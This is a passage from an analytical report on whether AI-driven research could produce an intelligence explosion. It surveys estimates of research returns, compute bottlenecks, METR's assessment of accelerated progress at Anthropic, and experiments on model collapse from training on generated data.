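Another uncertain number that can split a forecast in the same way is how well research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if the two are good substitutes, the returns to research determine whether software improvements alone can cause an intelligence explosion. If they are poor substitutes, such an explosion requires a much stronger condition, which would allow one even with a constant number of human researchers. Someone unsure which case holds should also be unsure which of two quite different futures to expect.

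Tadepalli drew the inputs of his two-threshold model at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. But the result shows how inputs that vary smoothly can produce a nearly even split between two kinds of growth.

### When the explosion comes

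The same belief about r gives a distribution of blow-up dates. Among the cases with r above 1, Li and colleagues find a median wait of 17.3 months, but 15% take longer than five years to blow up and 7% longer than ten. These long waits come from values of r barely above 1. At very long waits, doubling the time only halves the share of cases that have not yet blown up. The average wait is therefore infinite, although all of these cases blow up eventually.

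Dates can vary even when r is known exactly. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each one multiplies software quality by the same factor, and improvements come faster as the software gets better. With r fixed at 1.386, the range of dates depends on the size of the improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Average blow-up (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
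|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

With 1% improvements, the date depends on hundreds of short waits, and their random variations largely average out. With tenfold improvements, it depends on only a few waits, and the first is usually the longest. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time stays at 37% of its average as the explosion approaches, so the forecast doesn't get relatively sharper. All these figures illustrate the model and are not predictions about AI, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is.

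Luck of this kind widens the distribution of dates but leaves it with a single peak, because a sum of independent random waits like these always has one, whatever the size of the improvements. The forecast for capability on a particular date can have two peaks, because by that date capability may have exploded in some histories and hardly started to grow in others.

Öcal, Sukys and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Transient Bimodality*, study systems that move one way from a starting state to a final one. They find that two peaks tend to appear temporarily if the time of leaving the start varies by more than the typical time spent in between. Their main example is a population that dies out one member at a time. When deaths speed up as numbers fall, a collection of identical populations splits temporarily into those that are still large and those that are extinct, although the corresponding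 landscape never has a second valley.

We can apply their rule to Li and colleagues' model with the same million-fold ceiling. If each improvement is a doubling, the time to become a hundred times better has a standard deviation of about 6.9 months, while getting from there to the ceiling takes only 2.8 months on average. So for a period, most histories are either below the hundredfold mark or already at the ceiling. With 1% improvements, this split can last only a couple of months, because nearly all the blow-ups happen between 15.5 and 17.9 months.

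### States with no way out

A forecast can also become two-peaked without any assumption about how capability grows. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe and a 2% chance of reaching lasting safety. The chance that neither has happened after a century is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. The chance of catastrophe by then is about 32%, and the chance of lasting safety is about 63%. These numbers illustrate Bostrom's argument about humanity's long-run prospects, which works equally well whether AI progress is explosive or slow.

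Here too, the forecast depends on the horizon. After ten years, 74% of cases are still undecided, and after about 23 years, half are. These peaks never merge, unlike those that come from uncertainty about r.

The yearly chances also have to stay high enough. If both fell by a twentieth each year, to 0.95% and 1.9% in the second year, about 55% of cases would never be decided. The calculation assumes, too, that safety can be permanent. If a safe world had even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of slipping back into danger, catastrophe would be the only permanent state. Given enough time, the forecast would then have a single peak, at catastrophe.

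This calculation produces two peaks only because a civilisation that enters either of the two final states cannot leave it. The result looks much like a bistable system, but the calculation contains no feedback and no threshold. A civilisation that has not yet entered either state has the same odds of entering each one in its ninetieth year as in its first, whatever has happened in between, and nothing restores it after a small disturbance.

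### Two camps, or a different scale

Averaging the forecasts of two groups can produce a forecast with two peaks, even if every member's own forecast has only one. When the groups are equally large and have bell-shaped forecasts of the same width, the average has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

Published estimates of r are far enough apart for this to happen. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12) and another of 1.89 from language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Suppose half of a panel used the chess estimate with a normal distribution, and the other half used the language-model estimate with a log-normal distribution. The panel's average forecast would peak at about 0.8 and 1.7, with a dip near 1.2. The two peaks would reflect a disagreement about which kind of software is the better guide to AI research.

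A change of scale can also give a single forecaster's prediction two peaks. Suppose someone predicts the logarithm of the odds that a future system will answer a test question correctly, and their forecast is a bell curve centred on even odds with a standard deviation of 3. Converted to percentages, the forecast puts 23% of the probability on scores below 10%, another 23% on scores above 90%, and only 5% on scores between 45% and 55%. The belief is the same, but it now has two peaks because the percentage scale squeezes all very weak systems together near 0% and all very strong ones together near 100%.

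The software quality table has a milder version of this problem. Its scale goes up in factors of ten, which makes the middle range wide. On a linear scale up to a million, everything below 10,000 is in the bottom hundredth. After two years, about half the cases would be there, 47% would be at the top, and almost none would be in between.

### Would a small push change the ending?

Two properties of a bistable system near its threshold help to distinguish it from these cases. A small temporary push would make it end up in a different state, even under the same conditions. And if a change in conditions caused a shift, reversing the change would not reverse the shift, because of hysteresis.

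The growth model fails the first part of the test. Suppose r = 1.386 and λ = 1.40, and every laboratory halves its research effort for six months and then restores it. Progress during those months runs at about 38% of its normal pace, so the only effect is to delay the blow-up by about 3.7 months. In the earlier bistable model, a temporary cut could cause permanent collapse.

An experiment on rats shows what a positive result looks like. *Alternative stable states in the intestinal ecosystem* describes 58 rats whose drinking water contained different amounts of a gut irritant for a limited time. Thirty-eight or 45 days later, both their gut bacteria and their levels of inflammation fell into two groups. All the rats were living under identical conditions by then, so their current conditions could not explain the split.

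A sudden change can be fully reversible. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* compares two models of coral competing with algae. In the simpler one, a small drop in grazing often turns a coral reef into an algal one, but only about 6% of the randomly chosen parameter sets produce two stable states. In the rest, restoring the grazing brings the coral back. In the other model, which distinguishes between small and large algae, about 75% of the sets produce two stable states.

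Irreversibility alone does not show that a system has alternative stable states. Extinction, for example, is irreversible even when no feedback is involved. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, identify four kinds of experiment that they consider conclusive, all of which test predictions of hysteresis. They regard purely observational studies as open to other explanations.

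Even a system with two peaks and a positive feedback loop may not have two stable states. Razooky, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlatching positive feedback enables robust bimodality*, studied HIV, which either replicates in a cell or goes dormant. A viral protein boosts its own production, but this loop is too weakly nonlinear to create two stable states. When the researchers cut the loop and supplied the protein from outside, viral gene activity could still have two peaks, because the genetic switch turned on and off at random, slowly enough for cells to accumulate at both low and high activity.

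Repeated measurements can correct mistakes like this. *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (Ross, Laitinen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed human gut bacteria that earlier work had called bistable. It used short series of samples from 39 people to separate the steady pull on each group of bacteria from its random fluctuations. Three of the groups had two-peaked abundances but, according to the model, only one stable state. This can happen when fluctuations are larger near the stable state than away from it, so the system spends little time near that state.

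The observer also has to wait long enough. Bacteria that can digest lactose are a classic case of two-peaked gene activity, yet *Kinetic approaches to lactose operon induction and bimodality* (2013) notes that it is hard to show by experiment that the two groups are permanent rather than stages of a long transition. Anyone who compared AI projects after two years and found some stalled and others far ahead would face the same problem.

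A forecaster can also check their own forecast for hidden differences in conditions. *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India* describes this check for plants, which involves sorting the observations by environmental conditions and seeing whether two peaks remain within each group. For AI, the forecaster would make a separate forecast for each value of r. If each of those has one peak, the two peaks in the overall forecast came from not knowing r. If two peaks remain, they could come from luck, from states without an exit or from bistability, and the forecaster needs an account of the feedback to tell which.

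### What better measurement can remove

Peaks that come from an uncertain r disappear once someone measures r well enough. In the illustration, if r were within 10% of 1.5, every case would reach the ceiling within two years. If r were within 10% of 0.9, software would be between 16 and 38 times better than today. Precision matters most near the threshold, because an r within 10% of 1.25 would still allow anything from software about 145 times better than today to software at the ceiling.

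In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A government facing this kind of two-peaked forecast has good reason to pay for measurement, probably starting with the rate of efficiency progress, and to prepare plans it can change as results come in.

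Measurement helps less with states that cannot be left. Changing the odds of reaching them is more useful. In the earlier calculation, halving the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.5% would lower the share of cases that eventually end in catastrophe from a third to a fifth.

With bistability, both outcomes remain possible even when the conditions are known perfectly, because the result also depends on where the system starts and what disturbs it. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that this calls for a radically different view of management. Waiting for better data then risks a shift that is hard to reverse, a risk that is absent when only r is uncertain. Even someone who knew every parameter exactly would have to act before the system crossed its threshold.

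## Estimates of the feedback from past research and from AI companies

Most estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from years when people did nearly all the research. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, with both on a logarithmic scale. This ratio equals r when software improves at a steady percentage rate while effort keeps growing, because the extra effort must then be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If both efficiency and effort triple every year, r is 1.

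### What past progress implies

Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early estimate of the feedback in 2024 from the history of computer chess. A year later, Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range by comparing how quickly software efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made an estimate from computer vision. Tadepalli lists these results beside a new estimate based mainly on how quickly language models are getting cheaper to run.

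| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

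The two-peaked forecast in the last section uses a range that matches Ho and Whitfill's figures for computer vision. Their range for language models lies entirely above 1. If it is also a 90% interval, switching to it and fitting the same kind of curve raises the chance that r is above 1 from 74% to about 97%.

The estimate of r also depends on how effort is measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of threefold improvement in software efficiency a year. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, gives an r of about 1.3. Using the world's stock of AI chips instead, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, gives an r of 0.92. Counting only staff attributes to them any improvement that came from the extra chips.

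Estimates of software progress vary even more. Those in Tadepalli's four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year on a logarithmic scale, or from growth of about 9% a year to more than a tripling. Dividing each by his figure for staff growth gives values of r from 0.1 to 1.4.

The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If future progress is like this, a company with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent algorithms and get little benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality. Once algorithm quality exceeds T,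 improving the algorithms further adds nothing until T catches up.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill doubted that more analysis of historical data would settle the debate. They also worried that research might run short of computing power for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden also guessed that, once AI had taken over AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. The million-fold ceiling in the last section's illustration is at the bottom of that range. They gave a probability of about 60% that software improvements would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that they would produce more than ten. That leaves about 40% for less than three years and another 40% for three to ten. These guesses give a lot of probability to an acceleration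 that is large but limited.

### Cheaper to run, or able to do more

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 covers efficiency only, and his model has a second threshold for capability. No public list of research tasks exists, so he infers the share that AI can do from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

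To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that research work is distributed across task lengths like the long tasks in METR's test suite. In that pattern, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes only 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

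Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of his simulations, so the more likely obstacle is that AI doesn't get cheaper to run fast enough. Lowering the central efficiency return by only about 6% would bring it down to the threshold. The method also assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to research tasks of the same length, but a test task with a clear answer may be easier for AI than an equally long research problem without one.

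### When computing power is scarce

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a team with few chips can make up for the shortage by thinking harder.

Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally at the start. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips would produce 1.98 times as much research, and no number of researchers could more than double the original output. With an elasticity of 2, they would produce about 30 times as much, and output would have no upper limit.

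Even with an elasticity of 1, the usual middle case, self-sustaining acceleration is hard to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the same share holds for research as a whole, 1% more research labour adds about a third of 1% to research effort. With chips fixed, acceleration then sustains itself only if r is above 3, instead of 1, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high. The requirement is easier to meet if better software also lets experiments use less compute, because the software then increases both inputs.

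In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from changes in relative prices. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. The first treats computing power itself as the input. Computing power has become cheaper relative to researchers, and AI companies have bought so much more of it that its share of their spending has grown, as happens when two inputs are substitutes.

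The second version treats experiments close to the size of the largest models as the input. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than chip prices have fallen, so the cost of each such experiment has risen. Companies have nevertheless devoted a larger share of their spending to these experiments, as buyers do when they can't do without something. Both versions use the same spending record but differ in whether they assume a small experiment can replace a large one.

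Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. They don't think anyone knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

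### Loops that run through chips and money

AI could improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek work out when several kinds of progress can sustain one another. For every pair of things that accumulate, such as software and chips, they consider how much faster one accumulates when there is 1% more of the other. These numbers form a matrix, and growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole loop amplifies an increase once the increase has spread through every part.

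Suppose that 1% more software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip production by 0.4%, while 1% more chips speeds up software progress by 0.5% and chip production by 0.6%. Neither software nor chips can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 and 0.6 are both below 1. But 10% more software and 8% more chips together speed up software progress by 11% and chip production by 8.8%. Each rate rises by 1.1 times the percentage increase in its stock, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth accelerates. If the two links between software and chips were half as strong, the eigenvalue would be about 0.88 and growth would slow. The two laboratories in Burtsev's model crossed the threshold together in the same way.

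An r below 1 for software doesn't rule out acceleration in the wider economy. Chan and colleagues report that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. The hardware loop would be slower, since new factories take years to build.

Cunningham and colleagues add revenue to the feedback loop, since better AI earns more income, which pays for chips and data. Including this route means estimating five more elasticities, and there is hardly any evidence for several of them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, so the link through the whole economy looks weak so far. The link through a single AI company is easier to see, because AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.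 Even there, investors provide most of the money for research, and their expectations can change faster than the technology does.

### What AI companies report

Historical estimates can't show how much AI is contributing now. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

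These figures measure activity, and progress may not grow in proportion to activity. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but some of that code may be longer than necessary, and writing code is only part of research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold increase implies that a researcher's total output has more than doubled in every standard economic model that Kwa (2026) tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with this conclusion.

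Asking people directly also has problems. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. But METR's 2025 experiment, the best known on the subject, found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

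AI is also still uneven at research. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

### What one point of capability has to be worth

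Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to test the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, doubling the computing power used in training added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They also take the return to research to be 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For one doubling of software efficiency to lead to the next without any slowdown, a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, which means about 15% more research effort for each point.

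They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate the help they get from AI and because labour is only one input to research. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If the return to research were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the threshold would be only about 8% per point, and a true figure of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, so their result doesn't rule out self-sustaining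 acceleration in the near future.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

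Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

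METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

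Some readers looked for other explanations of the published scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including those models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Progress is faster after the jump in both readings, so they differ less than they seem to.

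A change in method can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures since 2023 and that the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and made the trend two to three times as fast. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's evidence that AI is now the main cause.

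The finding also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a document published in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of that document. METR's reviewers, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate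 of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Capability comes from both better software and larger training runs, so software progress has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, this implies that AI has sped up labour by four to nine times.

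Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends on two assumed weights and the reports may be inflated.

The same reasoning explains why many people underestimated how much help was needed. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their *AI 2027* scenario had placed that speedup about five months later, and they brought their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

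### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

A company can double its pace even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs, all of which have been growing at Anthropic.

The simplest case is a one-off gain. Suppose research effort triples every year, and software improves by an amount proportional to effort, so it also triples every year. Then AI tools double everyone's effort but never improve. Software improves fivefold in the first year after that, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Growth returns to its old pace because the faster progress has also used up the easier ideas, so the jump in the first year is not the start of a lasting acceleration.

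In this example, software has to improve ninefold every year to sustain twice the old pace. Staff and chips still supply a threefold increase in effort each year, so AI has to supply another threefold increase each year. If Anthropic's faster pace lasts, that will be evidence that AI's contribution keeps growing.

But a weak feedback loop can produce even a lasting doubling of the pace. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency now raises research effort by 41%, which on a logarithmic scale is half of what self-sustaining acceleration would require. As long as staff and chips keep supplying their threefold increase, software efficiency settles at a ninefold improvement every year, twice the old pace on the same scale. If they stop growing, the pace falls by about half within a year and keeps falling, because the feedback only amplifies the growth that staff and chips provide.

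METR's finding is therefore compatible with the result Cunningham and colleagues reached two months earlier. Their 9% per point is about 0.6 of the required 15%. A loop of that strength would eventually make software progress around 2.4 times as fast as without feedback, before counting any benefit from larger training runs. Someone who saw only the faster pace could easily mistake it for a loop above the threshold.

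Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that an intelligence explosion would follow. Davidson splits the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and this effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings suggest that the first stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought.

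A shortage of computing power would appear at the second stage. A speed-up of this size is evidence against the view that experiments already limit research severely. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, but Cotra's figures imply that software progress has already more than doubled. Research could still reach that limit later, however, and some algorithms may help only in larger training runs. As for the third stage, some recent gains came from new training methods that made progress easier. Davidson takes this as evidence that effort produces more capability than people had assumed, though only a little more if AI was the main cause of the speed-up.

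Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which the loop passes the threshold only for a while because AI improves just part of the work. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can reduce the amount used by only one of them. Progress on that part might accelerate for years, but even if it eventually needed no computing power, training would still use half as much as before.

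### Data that would show the loop's strength

The missing number is how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow it down, starting with records that companies already have. These include the growth rate of software efficiency, the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on AI labour. This matters more now that OpenAI's use of AI labour has grown so quickly, because the same progress would be less impressive if it took far more inputs.

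Spending records can't fully separate the effects of labour and computing power, because companies have increased both together. A laboratory could separate them by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they achieve. That would be expensive, but AI workers could stand in for some of the people. For less money, a company could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If managers said that doubling researchers alone would hardly help, their answers would suggest that labour and computing power are complements.

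Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure how much productivity rises as AI becomes more capable. In such a trial, teams could do the same kind of research with models a few points apart on the index. Repeating the trials with each generation of models would show whether the gain per point is rising towards 15%.

A rough version of that comparison is already possible. Self-reported gains at Anthropic rose from about fourfold in April 2026 to about twelvefold in November. Scores on METR's graph rise by about 29 points a year, or roughly 17 points in seven months. A threefold rise over 17 points is about 7% a point, which is no higher than the earlier 9%. This is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold, because the April and November figures came from different, informal questions and the two indices are not identical. The comparison shows why a company that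 publishes a larger speed-up should also publish how much its models had to improve to produce it.

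## Controlled experiments on AI systems that train or modify themselves

Researchers have run controlled experiments mostly on small loops in which a model learns from its own output or an agent edits its own code.

### Models trained on their own output

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each only on data the previous one had generated. Rare cases disappeared from the output and the rest became more and more alike, a decline that researchers now call model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues described the damage as "irreversible defects".

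One example of the mechanism is a loop that fits a bell curve to a sample, draws a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve, and fits again. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the expected spread shrinks by the same proportion each round. It halves about every 25 rounds with samples of ten, and about every 275 with samples of a hundred. Nothing in the loop restores the lost spread. Zero spread is an absorbing state, because a curve with no spread can only reproduce a single value. The loop approaches this state gradually, without crossing a threshold.

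Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping earlier data in this set-up. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, errors grew with every round. When they kept the original stories and every model's output, errors stayed level or fell. For a simple linear model, they calculated the difference exactly. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first round's error. Its middle column assumes that the generated dataset grows every round but the original data are still thrown away.

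| Rounds | Replace all data | Replace, with a growing dataset | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Keeping all the data works because the batch from round 100 makes up only a hundredth of the total, so its mistakes have little influence. The original data are also only a hundredth of the total by then, which fits badly with Hector Zenil's claim that self-training must degenerate if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. But the linear model is very simple, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found an exception in their own experiments. Models of human faces slowly got worse even when all the data were kept, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

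### Where the stability threshold lies

Bertrand and colleagues found a threshold by keeping the ratio of generated to real data, λ, fixed. In each round, they retrain a model on all the real data plus the generated data. They prove that if the model starts slightly away from its best fit, one round multiplies this error by at most k/(1 − k), where k = λ(1 + Lε/α). The term ε measures how far the best available model is from the real data, and L and α determine how much that gap affects k.

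The threshold for this multiplier is 1. Below 1 the error fades, much as a small improvement fades when Burtsev's reproduction number is below 1. If the model can match the real data perfectly, k equals λ and the proof guarantees stability when λ is below a half, meaning more than two-thirds of the training data are real.

The multiplier changes smoothly with the mix. For a perfect model, its upper bound is 0.33 at λ = 0.25, 0.67 at λ = 0.4 and 0.96 at λ = 0.49. The eventual result changes abruptly at a multiplier of 1, but the difference takes many rounds to become visible. With a multiplier of 0.95, an error shrinks to 60% of its original size in ten rounds, and with 1.05 it grows to 163%. If the same rule still holds after a hundred rounds, the first error has almost disappeared and the second has grown about 130-fold.

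Two-thirds real data is a cautious guarantee, and the actual threshold can be much lower. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) derives a sharper condition. For a perfect model with a single parameter, the multiplier equals the generated share of the data, so any amount of real data keeps it below one. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) finds that a constant 10% of real data controls the error in another simple model, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a difference.

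In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, the threshold for stable training depended on the images. Training on generated images alone always made quality deteriorate. On a dataset of small everyday pictures, one type of model stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. On faces, the same type was stable only when λ, the ratio of generated to real images, was below about a half. So experiments confirm that the mix of real and generated images affects stability, but they don't give one critical share that applies everywhere.

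Some later results look contradictory because they measure something else. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but a model that has stopped improving is not necessarily getting worse from round to round. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance held up when 10–20% of the data were generated, and describes damage that worsens gradually at higher shares. However, its experiments lasted only one to three rounds, which is too few to reveal the decline of a loop just past the threshold.

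None of this establishes two stable states. Bertrand and colleagues' proof covers only models that start near the best fit, so a second, degraded state could exist at the same mix. A researcher could test for one by restarting the loop from a collapsed model, with the mix unchanged, and seeing whether the model recovers. Anyone who has kept the original data can also reverse a collapse from outside the loop by training a new model on them.

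A stable state can also disappear without a fold. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models whose predictions alter the data they later learn from. For example, a video site might promote the videos it expects people to watch longest, which makes people watch them longer. If 90% of each prediction feeds back into viewing time, predictions settle at ten times the level that video quality alone would produce. At 99% they settle at a hundred times that level, and at 100% they never settle. The stable state moves off to infinity, whereas in a fold it would meet an unstable state. Engineers can restore the stable state by penalising large predictions. With feedback of 120% and a penalty of 0.5, each round multiplies a disturbance by 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, so disturbances shrink.

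Models on the internet also learn from one another's output. In Wei and colleagues' network, suppose model A multiplies disturbances by 1.2 and model B by 0.6, and each takes half its generated data from A and half from B. The pair's multiplier is 0.9, so B stabilises A. Models that all have multipliers below 1 cannot become unstable by joining this network, because each still uses the same amount of generated data, drawn from more sources. By contrast, Burtsev's laboratories could cross the threshold together because what they learned from others added to their own feedback.

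### Agents that rewrite their own code

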